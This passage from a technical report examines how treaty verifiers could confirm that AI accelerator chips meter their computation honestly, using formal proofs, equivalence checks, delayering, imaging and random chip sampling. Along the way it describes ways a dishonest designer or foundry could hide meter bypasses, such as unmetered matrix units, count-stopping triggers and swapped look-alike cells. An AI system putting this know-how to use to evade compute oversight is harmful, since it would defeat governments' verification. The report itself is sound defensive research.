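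The rules for taint bits can be crude or precise. For an AND gate, whose output is 1 only if inputs a and b are both 1, a crude rule taints the output if either input is tainted. A precise rule leaves the output untainted if b is untainted and 0, because the output is then 0 whatever a is. Even precise rules raise false alarms when they are applied one gate at a time. If a is "c and d" and b is "(not c) and d", then a and b can never both be 1, so the output is always 0. The taint from c can still reach the output, because the rule for the last gate doesn't depend on how a and b are related.

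On an open-source processor core with 136,000 cells, Fan and colleagues found that precise taint tracking made the design 5.8 times as large and simulation 144 times slower. They reduced this overhead by starting with crude rules and adding precision only where it removed false alarms. Averaged over several cores, the slowdown fell from about 35 times to 1.8 times. Taint simulation covers only the programs that testers run, however, so it can find leaks but can't prove that there are none.

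For the example accelerator, auditors could use self-composition with the firmware-controlled registers as the source and the count as the sink. They would have to assume that both copies complete the same operations, because firmware legitimately affects the count by starting work. In the pause example, the two counts would begin to diverge as soon as one copy's firmware wrote to the register.

Taint tracking could also help the auditors find circuits missing from their definition of operations(t). They would taint the data arriving from memory, disconnect the outputs of every metered unit, and check whether tainted data could still get back to memory. Many harmless paths would remain because chips constantly copy data, so the auditors would have to work out which of the remaining paths contain circuits that can multiply.

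### Comparing two copies of the same design

Comparing two copies of a circuit can also reveal a hardware Trojan without any description of what the circuit should do. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives the copies the same inputs but allows them different histories. Its accelerators are small circuits for a single task, mostly encryption. Such a circuit is non-interfering if its result for a given input doesn't depend on anything it received earlier or later. If the two copies behave differently, the circuit may contain a Trojan.

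The method relies on interval property checking. Because each copy can start in any state, the solver can pick a state in which a Trojan's trigger has already fired in one copy and not in the other. It doesn't have to find the sequence of events that fires the trigger, so a trigger that takes a billion steps is no harder than one that takes two. The steps are:

1. Trace the wiring to find F₁, the set of all storage elements and outputs that the inputs can affect within one clock cycle.
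2. Prove that if both copies receive the same inputs in cycle t, all the signals in F₁ match in cycle t+1.
3. Find F₂, the set of signals that F₁ can affect within one cycle, and prove that if F₁ matches in cycle t, F₂ matches in cycle t+1.
4. Repeat for F₃, F₄ and so on until no new signals appear. Inspect any counterexample, which points to the exact signals that differ.
5. List every storage element and output that is in none of these sets. The inputs can't affect such a signal, so it may belong to a Trojan that runs on its own, such as a timer.

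Duque Antón and colleagues prove that these short checks fail exactly when one long check over all the cycles would fail. They also argue that the method catches every sequential Trojan (one whose trigger depends on past events). One of the comparisons fails if the payload changes a signal that the inputs can reach, and if it changes only other signals, the final coverage check lists them. A payload that changes no storage element or output does no harm visible in the RTL.

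They tested the method on the encryption circuits in the Trust-Hub collection, where it found all 28 Trojans they list. The comparison in step 2 exposed 23 of these, later comparisons exposed four, and the coverage check exposed one. Checking each property took one to three seconds on a desktop processor. After receiving four particular messages in a fixed order, one Trojan leaked the key by making the circuit's power use depend on it. The checker had no information about power use, but it found this Trojan because the shift register that drew the extra power held different values in the two copies.

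The proof raised no false alarms on the clean versions of the AES circuits. Trust-Hub had no clean versions of the RSA circuits, so the researchers removed the Trojans by hand, and the proof raised two false alarms on the resulting circuits. The researchers left out three circuits whose Trojans are purely combinational, which means the trigger depends only on the current input. Both copies receive the same input, so both triggers fire together and the copies still match.

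Processors are harder because an instruction's result is supposed to depend on earlier instructions. Duque Antón and colleagues found the Trojan in a serial-port controller, which also has more complicated behaviour than an encryption circuit, after dealing with three false alarms. They left processors to future work. Chuah, Appold and Leinmüller, in *Reliable Hardware Trojan Detection for RISC-V Processors using Formal Verification and Automation*, instead write properties for what the processor should do and how its signals should connect. Their full proofs take less than 24 hours, but their complete set of properties covers only Trojans that modify the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. That is still encouraging for metering, because a meter is also a single register that should change only in specified ways.

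### Why the meter needs its own properties

Duque Antón and colleagues didn't test an AI accelerator or a meter, so we can only infer how the two-copy method would perform on either. It would probably miss the simplest bypass, a matrix unit that never reports to the meter. Such a unit behaves the same way whatever the chip did before, so the two copies match and the design passes. A matrix unit that does eight times the declared work would pass for the same reason.

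The meter itself would constantly trigger false alarms, because it is designed to store a record of past activity. The solver can start one copy with a count of 1,000 and the other with a count of 5, and the two counts will never match. Duque Antón and colleagues handle harmless differences like this by assuming that the affected signal is equal in both copies.

Assuming equal counts in both copies of a meter is dangerous. Suppose a Trojan stops the count once it passes 10^20. With equal counts, the Trojan is either active in both copies or dormant in both, so comparing them shows no difference. The designer wouldn't even need to add a suspicious counter as the trigger, because the meter already counts. Hallman, Landoll and colleagues found in *An Automated Pre-silicon IP Trustworthiness Assessment for Hardware Assurance* that an automated scan missed the Trojans in 10 designs. Most of these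 designs used triggers that counted ordinary control events, which the scan had trouble detecting because such counters look like normal code.

Auditors could let the starting counts differ and compare how much the count rises in each copy. That would expose the Trojan that stops at 10^20, provided that both copies complete the same number of operations. But stating that condition requires a definition of operations(t), and with that definition the auditors can prove the counting property directly. The counting property also catches the unit that never reports, if the definition includes that unit.

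The two-copy method is better suited to parts of the chip whose output shouldn't depend on earlier operations, such as the circuit that computes hashes for the root of trust. It might also work on the matrix units. However, many designs load one of the matrices in advance and keep it for later instructions, which would cause legitimate differences between the copies.

### What a proof leaves out

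A proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down. Hallman and colleagues point out that engineers can prove the absence of functional Trojans if they have an independent, trusted and complete model of the circuit to compare it with, but that such models usually don't exist and are expensive to build. Kunz and colleagues describe a way to write properties so completely that any two designs that satisfy them must behave identically, which rules out undocumented functions. An engineer who covers a design's entire behaviour with interval property checking or a similar method verifies about 2,000 lines of RTL per month. At that rate, a million-line accelerator would take 500 person-months, while the meter, the root of trust and the wiring between them, which might come to 20,000 lines, would take ten.

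Language models can suggest properties, but they aren't yet thorough enough to rely on alone. *ATLAS* (Tashdid, Tasnia and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to look for weaknesses in three deliberately flawed chip designs and to write properties that would expose them. GPT-5 identified 39 of 48 weaknesses and wrote correct properties for 33. Newer models would probably do better. A verifier that needs only four main properties should write them itself and use a model to look for gaps.

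Auditors can test a set of properties by damaging the design on purpose. They could disconnect a matrix unit from the meter in a copy of the RTL and confirm that the counting property now fails. If it still passes, the definition of operations(t) is incomplete, or the assumptions contradict each other. When no state can satisfy all the assumptions, the checker will prove any property. This is a serious risk when the designer supplies the assumptions, so the verifier should demand a proof or a physical reason for each assumption.

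A chip can also be too large for the checker. Rahman, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification*, conclude that proofs work well for selected parts of a chip but are rarely enough for a whole system, because the number of states grows too large and realistic software is hard to model. They recommend adding emulation, which runs the RTL on special hardware at millions of cycles per second. Testers can then boot the real firmware and run it for hours, but at a million cycles per second, an hour of emulation covers only 1.8 seconds of operation for a chip that runs at two billion cycles per second.

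Breaking the problem into parts seems more promising for a meter. Auditors can prove that each matrix unit reports its work correctly, that the adders between the units and the meter lose nothing, and that the meter adds what it receives. One proof can serve for all identical copies of a matrix unit. *Scaling Up Hardware Accelerator Verification using A-QED with Functional Decomposition* (2021) took a similar approach to accelerators with millions of gates, splitting each into smaller ones and checking that the same input always gave the same output. The method was effective on more than 100 versions, many of them with bugs. If the checker runs out of time on some part before finding a proof or a counterexample, the verifier should treat the claim as unproven, because otherwise a dishonest designer could benefit from making the logic hard to analyse.

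Auditors can prove the counting property for all possible firmware, including malicious versions, by leaving every register that firmware controls free to change in any cycle. This works only if the properties don't depend on firmware behaving well. If firmware passes the count to the root of trust, the signing property will fail, because firmware could report a smaller number. The simplest solution is to wire the meter directly to the root of trust.

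The RTL also describes an idealised chip in which every bit is exactly 0 or 1 and every signal arrives on time. On a real chip, an operator could disturb the voltage so that the meter misses some additions while the matrix units keep working. Kunz and colleagues write that formal verification of analog behaviour is at an early stage. *CktFormalizer* (2026), a system for describing circuits and proving properties of them, does not cover gate timing, the electrical effects of wiring or any changes after synthesis. The verifier has to show separately that the netlist, the layout and the finished chip match the RTL.

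### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, engineers had two main options for proving properties of a chip design. Property checkers are largely automatic but work poorly on arithmetic circuits, which make up most of an accelerator. Theorem provers, programs in which people build a proof step by step, can handle arithmetic but required so much expert labour that companies mostly reserved them for special cases such as floating-point units. AI systems can now do much of this labour.

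In *CircuitProver*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write proofs for 63 small circuits, which averaged only 43 lines of code. The agents used Lean, a language whose core program checks every step of a proof. They proved all 63 circuits, in about eight and a half minutes each on average. Each proof covers every permitted size of a circuit, so an adder needs only one proof for all widths. Results depended heavily on the AI model. With the same method, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 31 circuits, Sonnet 4.6 solved 47, Sonnet 5 solved 60 and Opus 4.8 solved all 63.

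Later in 2026, Cao, Li and colleagues applied the method to the kind of hardware a meter would have to cover. In *QiMeng-TheoremV* (2026), they proved that the 8-bit matrix unit of NVDLA, Nvidia's open accelerator, gives the same results as Nvidia's own C++ model for every possible input. The unit takes up 35,320 lines when translated into Lean, and the C++ model takes up 561. The work took 6 hours and 48 minutes with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model, while a commercial equivalence checker had not finished after 24 hours.

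The main obstacle was that the RTL spreads a calculation over many cycles and unusual number formats, whereas the model does it in a few lines. Cao and colleagues had an agent propose intermediate descriptions between the two. The agent first tested each description on random inputs, which exposes most mistakes within seconds, and then passed the remaining steps to other agents to prove in parallel. If a step was too hard, it added another description in between. For a unit that multiplies and adds floating-point numbers, the agents found a proof in about 30 hours with these descriptions, but had none after 48 hours without them.

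The NVDLA result matters if a designer understates what its matrix units can do. If the verifier can prove that a unit computes exactly the product of two 16 × 16 matrices, it no longer has to trust the designer for the figure of 8,192 operations in the counting property. The proof would have to cover all of the unit's outputs, because the unit could otherwise do extra work and send the results out through a connection that the comparison ignores.

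Cao and colleagues also found a real fault in PicoRV32, a small open-source processor, while trying to prove that it follows its official instruction set. Processors are supposed to ignore one field of the FENCE instruction, but PicoRV32 sets the register named in that field to zero. The agents found this without being asked to look for it, because they couldn't prove that FENCE leaves the registers unchanged. A harmless-looking instruction that clears a register would make a good bypass on a metered chip, so it is encouraging that an attempt at a complete proof exposed one.

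Having agents write these proofs is cheap compared with human labour. The agents used 9.3 million tokens, or pieces of text, on the NVDLA unit, which would cost under $100 even at $10 per million. An engineer working at 2,000 lines per month would need about a year and a half for 35,320 lines. The comparison is rough, because 35,320 lines is the length of the Lean translation, not the RTL, a matrix unit is repetitive, and the 2,000-line figure is an average over other kinds of design. Even if the comparison is wrong by a factor of 100, the labour of writing proofs is no longer a good reason to leave the meter of a major AI accelerator unproven.

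People still have to decide what to prove. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor*, produced the first such proof for a multicore processor design that executes instructions out of order. The proof holds for any number of cores. Agents based on Claude and OpenAI's Codex wrote most of it, but Lee and Kang designed the initial specifications themselves and had to approve any change to them. In one task they reviewed about 500 lines of definitions that an agent had written. An agent found an error in one of their specifications and proposed the correct fix. In another case an agent modelled a group of memory instructions wrongly, and Lee and Kang had to suggest a better approach. Their design lacks caches and some of the features that make commercial processors fast.

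None of these projects dealt with a dishonest designer or proved anything about a complete AI accelerator. TheoremV also handles only circuits that run on a single clock that never stops. Large chips have several clocks and stop some of them to save power. If the meter's clock stops while the matrix units keep running, the meter stops counting. The verifier would also have to prove that the meter's clock ticks whenever a matrix unit's does, or require that they share one clock.

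### Checking a proof that the designer supplies

A verifier shouldn't accept the designer's word that its own software has proved the four claims, because the designer could have altered the software, the assumptions or the RTL that it read. The verifier can accept a proof from any source, including the designer or an AI model, if it checks the proof independently. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) relies on the fact that checking a proof certificate is much simpler than finding the proof. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which a language model proposes steps and conventional proof software checks whether they are valid.

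This would let a treaty place the burden of proof on the designer. The verifier would write the four properties, and the designer would have to submit RTL and a proof that it satisfies them. The verifier would then check the proof with its own copy of Lean. The proof for the NVDLA unit has 121,175 lines, but auditors need to read only the statement at the end, the definitions it uses and any assumptions. They also have to check that the file contains no shortcuts, such as Lean's "sorry" command, which marks a step as done without proving it. Yang and colleagues rejected any proof that contained such shortcuts.

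The program that translates the RTL into Lean is probably the easiest part to exploit, because the proof covers the translation rather than the RTL itself. Cao and colleagues tested their translator thoroughly against standard simulators but didn't prove it correct. Such tests are good at catching accidental errors, but a dishonest designer could study the translator and look for RTL that it interprets differently from the software that produces the netlist. The verifier could make this harder by requiring a proof for each of two translators written by separate teams, and by not telling the designer which translators it will use until the RTL is final.

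## Checking finished chips against the approved design

A proof about the RTL applies to the finished chips only if the foundry manufactured that design. The designer could give auditors clean files and send the foundry different ones, so the verifier has to connect the approved RTL to the chips in the data centre. That takes three comparisons: the RTL with the netlist, the netlist with the layout, and the layout with the silicon. Software can compare the files gate by gate. Comparing the layout with the silicon is much harder, because the most reliable method destroys the chip.

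### From RTL to netlist

Equivalence checking proves that two descriptions of a circuit behave the same. Synthesis software rearranges logic so thoroughly that the netlist rarely resembles the RTL, but it usually keeps the same storage elements. The checker takes advantage of this:

1. Match each storage element in the RTL with one in the netlist, mostly by name.
2. For each matched pair, find the logic that computes its next value. Call this f in the RTL and g in the netlist.
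3. Have a SAT solver look for a state s and inputs x for which f(s, x) ≠ g(s, x).
4. Do the same for the chip's outputs.

If the solver proves that no such values exist, two circuits that start in the same state will behave identically in every later cycle. Suppose the RTL lets the count rise when "(a and b) or (a and c)" is true, and the netlist uses the smaller circuit "a and (b or c)". The solver will find no values that make these differ. If someone has changed the netlist to "a and (b or c) and not d", the solver will return a case in which a, b and d are all 1, even if that combination rarely occurs in practice.

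Each question concerns one clock cycle and a small part of the chip, so companies routinely check whole designs this way. (The commercial checker that couldn't finish NVDLA's matrix unit had a harder job, because it was comparing the unit with a C++ model that has no matching storage elements.)

A passing result still depends on the checker's settings. Before manufacture, software normally adds scan chains to the netlist. These chains link the storage elements so that factory engineers can read and set them. The RTL doesn't contain them, so engineers usually tell the checker to assume that the test mode is off. The checker would then pass a netlist whose test circuitry freezes the meter. Auditors therefore have to prove the fourth claim again on the netlist with the scan chains in place.

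RTL can also leave some outputs unspecified so that the synthesis software can produce the most efficient circuit, and the checker accepts any result for those outputs. The verifier should forbid unspecified outputs in the meter and the root of trust. Checkers can also miss changes inside memories and analog circuits, because they often compare only the connections to these blocks. The verifier should also require an explanation for any storage element in the netlist that has no counterpart in the RTL.

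### From netlist to layout

To compare the netlist with the layout, software first works out the circuit from the shapes in the layout. A strip of gate material crossing active silicon forms a transistor. Touching metal shapes form a wire, and vias, which are small vertical metal plugs, join wires on different layers. The software then checks that the recovered circuit has the same components and connections as the netlist. Every designer does this before ordering masks, and auditors could repeat it with their own copy of the software.

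Auditors would need the foundry's help, because designers often work with only the outlines of the standard cells, and the foundry fills in the transistors later. Baker and colleagues also say that the layout must contain no analog additions, meaning parts that don't work as logic gates. A capacitor, for example, stores charge, which a list of gates can't describe. Auditors should therefore require every shape in the layout to belong to a known cell, a wire, a via or a declared analog block.

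The verifier can then compute a hash of the approved layout and ask the foundry to confirm that the file it received has the same hash. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues) similarly recommends protected file submission, strict access controls and logs of every change as the baseline for all technical measures, because these leave fewer opportunities for tampering. Under a treaty, the foundry would have to report directly to the verifier, since a dishonest designer could falsify its own logs.

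Confirming a hash takes almost no effort, and it is strong evidence if the foundry is honest. If the designer and the foundry are in the same country and its government wants both to cheat, the evidence is much weaker, and the verifier has to examine the chips.

### Why power and timing measurements need a reference

The cheapest way to examine a finished chip is to measure its power use and timing. Extra logic draws power and slows the signals that pass through it, so a laboratory can measure chips known to be clean and look for others that differ.

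The differences are very small. If a bypass added 1,000 gates to an accelerator with 5 billion, and power were spread evenly among the gates, the bypass would use 0.14 milliwatts of the 700 watts that an H100 can draw. Two clean chips can differ by several percent because manufacturing is not perfectly uniform. The laboratory needs a set of clean chips to learn how much variation is normal, and even then it has to measure small regions of the chip separately to have any chance of finding such a bypass.

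If the designer put the bypass in every chip, the laboratory has no clean chips to compare against and will treat the extra power use as normal. Simulating the expected power from the approved layout avoids this problem, but even a 1% error in the simulation would be 7 watts, or 50,000 times the extra power use.

To partly fill the gap, the laboratory could measure some chips and then take them apart. If they match the approved layout, their measurements can serve as the reference for the rest. This would help catch a foundry that altered only some chips. Dorschel and colleagues consider power measurements and functional tests cheap enough for routine use, but say these checks give only limited assurance because they can miss a rare trigger.

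### Delayering and electron microscopy

The more direct method is to look at the circuit by delayering the chip, which means removing its layers one at a time and imaging each. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) describes the steps. Inspectors open the package with chemicals or tools, then remove material by etching with liquids or plasma and by polishing. They photograph each exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope, which can show much finer detail than a light microscope. Software stitches the images together and converts them into shapes. If the inspectors know which part of the chip matters, they can ignore the rest.

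Modern chips make this difficult. Their layers are so thin that inspectors need special equipment to tell how much of one remains. Polishing particles about 50 nanometres (nm) wide can destroy or cover whole features, and soft copper can smear until separate wires seem to touch. Laboratories have nevertheless delayered whole chips made on a 10 nm process, by starting from the back of the silicon. (A process's name once gave the size of its smallest features but is now mostly a label for its generation. The H100 uses a version of TSMC's 4 nm process.)

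Inspectors can compare the images with the approved layout, which only requires them to notice differences, or they can reconstruct the netlist from the images and run an equivalence check against the approved one. Reconstruction also works when the designer discloses nothing, though the inspectors must then work out what the gates are for. *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) traces how methods for doing this have developed from manual analysis to graph theory and machine learning.

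### Forty changes in four chips

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) describes the best public test of comparing chips with their layouts. The researchers worked with Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office. A red team made small changes, and a blue team had to find them.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test on four finished chips. The researchers couldn't add anything to the chips, so the red team created mismatches by altering the design files. The team made ten changes at random positions in each set of files. At four of these positions, the chip had a working cell where the altered files showed only filler. At the other six, the chip had a different working cell from the one in the altered files.

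The blue team milled away most of the silicon from the back of each chip, etched off the rest and photographed the exposed transistor layer. Software lined the images up with the layout and cut out a small picture of every cell. It checked for added cells by looking for vias where there should have been only filler, which has none. It checked for replaced cells by comparing each cell with a reference picture of the same cell type.

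| Process | Cells | Area imaged | Imaging time | Changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Puschner and colleagues think better microscopes and software would help. They did not work in a clean room, and dust and debris affected 161 cells. On the smallest chip, a speck or hair could hide a whole row.

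An accelerator is far larger than the chips tested. At the 28 nm chip's false-alarm rate, 5 billion gates would produce about 1.2 million false alarms. Checking a second chip would help, because dust is unlikely to fall in the same place on both. If all the false alarms were equally random, only about 300 would appear at the same position on both chips, but more would recur because some cells look like others. Comparing two chips also works only for a change that both contain, which is what the verifier should expect if the designer sent the foundry a layout other than the approved one.

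The blue team imaged only the layer that contains the cells. If someone disconnected the meter by moving a wire in a higher layer, every cell would still be in place and the chip would pass. To check the meter's connections, inspectors also have to image the wiring, which requires removing many more layers.

### Cells that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues went back to the same images to find out whether blurry pictures had caused the misses or whether some cells really do look the same. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. To get a reliable pattern for each type of cell, they lined up 50 copies and kept the vias that appeared in most of them. They then gave every pair of cell types a similarity score:

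similarity = vias that match / all vias in both cells

If two cells have 16 vias in total and 12 of these line up, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical. To look for replaced cells, the researchers checked whether each cell fitted another type better than the one in the layout.

This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the original study had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip and from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip. They rose from 11 to 16 on the 40 nm chip and from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, where the software misclassified bright spots in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods, because they fail for different reasons.

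The perfect score could give a false sense of security, because the original red team had replaced cells at random. Dorschel and colleagues also looked for the cells hardest to tell apart. They found pairs of cells that do different things but have exactly the same via pattern: one pair at 90 nm, one at 40 nm and five at 28 nm. The closest pair at 65 nm scored 0.97. In most of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output of the other. For instance, an inverter can look just like a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged.

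Sharper images of the same layer wouldn't solve this. Cells had an average similarity of 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older libraries but 0.5 at 28 nm, and Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become even more alike as processes shrink. They had only one library per process, so this is only a prediction about leading chips. Imaging the lowest metal layer would separate some pairs, though probably not the exact opposites. Imaging that shows dopants could also distinguish some of them. It would be expensive for a whole chip but might be practical for a meter.

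A simple precaution is to keep the look-alike cells out of the design. Excluding nine cell types from a small 28 nm processor increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. The foundry could still put one of those cells into the silicon, but the cell would no longer resemble any in the approved design. A treaty verifier could compile the list of banned cells once for each library and check the approved netlist against it.

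Both studies assume that the designer is honest and that any tampering happens on the way to the foundry or inside it, so their methods are useful against a dishonest designer only after an audit has approved the layout. The methods also take their reference for each cell type from the chip itself. If a foundry working with the designer altered every copy of a cell type, the altered version would become the reference. Dorschel and colleagues mention that inspectors can take the via patterns from the foundry's cell library instead. The verifier should do this, preferably with a copy of the library that it obtained before the designer chose the process.

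### X-ray and infrared imaging

A method that left the chip intact would let the verifier inspect the chips that the operator uses. X-ray imaging comes closest to this. In ptychography, researchers scan an X-ray beam across a sample and record the patterns of scattered X-rays. A computer then reconstructs the sample's structures from these patterns. Repeating the scan from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

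Physics Today (2024) reports that a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland improved the resolution of X-ray imaging from about 15 nm to 4 nm. The main cause of blur was a slight wobble in the X-ray beam, which the team measured and corrected for by replacing each long exposure with a burst of short ones. The images showed individual transistors in a commercial chip made on a 7 nm process. According to Electronics360, the method can image through about 5 micrometres of a chip, whereas a transmission electron microscope images to a depth of 10 to 30 nm.

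The main limitation is speed. Collecting the data for the image took 40 hours, which covers only about 130 cubic micrometres at the team's rate of 14,000 points per second, with each point a cube 4 nm wide. According to Physics Today, an upgrade to the synchrotron, the particle accelerator that produces the X-rays, could in theory reduce the 40 hours to one. At that speed, one instrument would still need about 3,600 years to image an H100 to a depth of 5 micrometres. But a block of 40,000 transistors, the most Petrie allows for one security block, would take up about 400 square micrometres at the H100's density, and the instrument could image it to the same depth in about 16 hours.

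Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, confirm that X-ray methods are still too slow for inspecting chips on a large scale. They hope to speed up the imaging by using the regular, layered structure of chips, which would also reduce the radiation dose. The dose matters because X-rays can damage a circuit, and an operator won't want a chip back if the inspection has shortened its life. Sharper images also keep less depth in focus. That depth shrinks with the square of the resolution, so resolving details half as large leaves only a quarter of it.

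Infrared imaging is cheaper and faster, but much less sharp. Silicon is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength above roughly 1,000 nm, so a camera can see the transistor layer through the back of a chip if the package leaves it exposed. A microscope can't separate details closer together than about

d = λ / (2 × NA)

where λ is the wavelength and NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. In air, NA can't exceed 1, so d is about 500 nm. Special lenses that touch the silicon can reach an NA of around 3, which reduces d to about 170 nm. Neighbouring gates on a leading process are only about 50 nm apart, so infrared can show the outline of a block but not its individual gates.

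Outlines could still be useful for metering. A hidden matrix unit that added a tenth to the chip's computing power would need roughly a tenth as much area as the declared units, and infrared imaging could easily show something that large, but not a missing wire between a declared unit and the meter. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on a Flashbots forum, mentions X-ray ptychography and a combination of infrared imaging with scan chains as somewhat promising alternatives to destroying chips.

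### Whether inspectors can check a leading chip after manufacture

Two of the most detailed reports on verifying AI agreements disagree about how feasible it is to check finished chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, concludes that checking a completed chip "does not appear to be technically feasible" beyond a certain level of miniaturisation and complexity. Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, think inspectors could delayer a random sample of chips quickly enough if they worked in parallel and examined only selected parts.

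Harack and colleagues are pessimistic for several reasons. There is no known way to image tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers without destroying the chip. They are also unsure whether destructive imaging would work on such a chip. Nobody can prove that two chips are identical, so even if dozens pass inspection, others might contain a backdoor. They conclude that rival states should either build advanced chips together or avoid relying on them for verification, perhaps by using simpler chips that inspectors can check directly. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions about verification so that their proposals will still work if conditions are bad.

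Baker and colleagues mainly address the worry that delayering would take too long, and suggest three ways to speed it up. Inspectors could use a separate copy of the chip for each layer and expose all the layers at once. They could also image several samples at the same time, and scan each layer with many electron beams. Some machines that draw photomasks already use about 260,000 beams. Baker and colleagues accept that this would be expensive, and they class delayering, scanning and circuit verification as technically challenging.

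At the speed of Bochum's 28 nm scan, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image a single layer of an H100, which measures 814 mm². A hundred microscopes would take just under two weeks. For a block of one square millimetre, one microscope would need less than two days per layer. The H100's smaller features would require more detailed images, which would take longer.

Much of the disagreement comes from different goals for the inspection. Harack and colleagues want assurance about every chip. They acknowledge that random inspection could greatly constrain a cheater who has to modify a lot of hardware, but it can't protect a system that one modified chip is enough to defeat, for instance by giving an outsider access to a whole cluster's secret data. Random inspection works better for enforcing a limit on training computation, because a cheater would need thousands of altered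 chips to exceed the limit.

Baker and colleagues also assume that inspectors can concentrate on certain components, such as a known security module. Examining that module closely could show that it matches its layout, but the assumption is less convincing for a meter because an unmetered matrix unit could be anywhere on the chip. Inspectors would have to image the meter, the root of trust and the wires that connect them to the matrix units in full detail, then check the rest of the chip at a lower resolution for any large block that isn't in the approved layout. This seems feasible, but nobody has publicly demonstrated it on an AI accelerator, and the newest process in the Bochum tests dates from around 2011.

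### How many chips to destroy

Suppose an operator has N chips, of which K contain a bypass, and inspectors destroy n chosen at random. The number of ways to choose n chips is C(N, n), and C(N − K, n) of these choices contain no altered chip. The chance of picking at least one altered chip is therefore

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

Inspectors who destroy 300 of 100,000 chips have about a 95% chance of picking an altered chip if 1% of the chips contain the bypass, but only about 26% if 0.1% do. The table shows how this chance changes with sample size. It assumes, as before, that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second for 100 days and that the inspectors always recognise an altered chip.

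| Altered chips | Operations they could hide | 9 destroyed | 300 destroyed | 3,000 destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29,000 (29%) | 10^26 | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 3.5 × 10^24 | 9% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 3.5 × 10^23 | 1% | 26% | 95% |

A verifier needs to sample only a few chips to catch someone hiding an entire run of 10^26 operations. At $25,000 per chip, a sample of nine costs $225,000, a sample of 300 costs $7.5 million, and a sample of 3,000 costs $75 million. The verifier can choose the sample size based on how much hidden computation it can tolerate. It also has to consider how long altered chips could run, because 1,000 of them could hide 10^26 operations in about eight years.

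Inspectors don't recognise every altered chip. If an inspection detects the bypass with probability q, the chance of success is approximately

P ≈ 1 − (1 − qK/N)^n

If inspectors sample 300 chips from a batch in which 1% are altered, and recognise each altered chip they examine with probability q = 0.8, their chance of detecting at least one falls from 95% to about 91%. The drop is small because the sample will probably contain several altered chips, and the inspectors need to recognise only one.

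Exposing a different layer on each chip, as Baker and colleagues suggest, has a larger effect on the probability of detection. If 300 chips are divided among 15 layers, the inspectors see each layer on only 20 chips. If 1% of the chips have a change that is visible on just one layer, the probability that the inspectors see it drops from 95% to about 18%. They would need about 4,500 chips to return to 95%. The inspectors should therefore expose different layers on different chips only when they expect every chip to have the same change, because any 15 chips can then supply a complete set of layers.

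### When every chip has the same hidden change

If the designer sent the foundry a layout that differs from the approved one, every chip made from it contains the bypass. K then equals N, so any chip the inspectors choose will contain it. Detection depends only on whether they can see the change.

The formula with q treats each inspection as an independent chance to notice the bypass. That is reasonable if the misses are caused by dust or noise, which vary from chip to chip. It is wrong if the foundry replaced a cell with one that has exactly the same via pattern, because the images of every chip will then match the layout, and q and P will both be 0 for any number of chips.

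Inspectors often won't know which situation they are in. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that their method can detect this kind of change, and that if it can, it will detect it on every altered chip. Destroying more chips can then never raise the chance of detection above 80%. If they destroy 300 chips and 1% of chips are altered, there is a 95% chance that the sample includes an altered chip, so the chance of detection is 0.8 × 95%, or about 76%. It would be 91% if the method instead had a separate 20% chance of missing each altered chip.

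The verifier would do better to spend money on a different method than on additional chips. It could image dopants in the meter on a few chips, examine the wiring from the front, or give samples to a second laboratory with other equipment. It could also ban the look-alike cells before manufacture.

### Drawing the sample

The sampling formula assumes that every chip is equally likely to be chosen. A dishonest designer would try to make sure that inspectors receive clean ones. The workshop notes on Flashbots' forum warn that it isn't enough for a buyer to purchase extra chips and test them, because the buyer may be colluding with the manufacturer and has to convince other people too. The workshop did not arrive at a complete protocol, but it outlined one for chips on sale:

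1. The manufacturer publicly registers every chip in a batch.
2. A public source of random numbers chooses which chips to inspect.
3. The inspectors publish their results.
4. Another random draw assigns the remaining chips to buyers.

If the designer also operates the accelerator, inspectors should probably draw the sample after the chips are installed, and remove the chosen chips from the racks themselves. If the designer knew earlier which chips would be chosen, it could build those chips from a clean layout. The sample should include chips from every set of masks, since a second set could produce a different chip under the same product name. Replacement chips need to go through the same draw. The formula also covers only registered chips, so inspectors should check that every chip they see in the data centre is registered.

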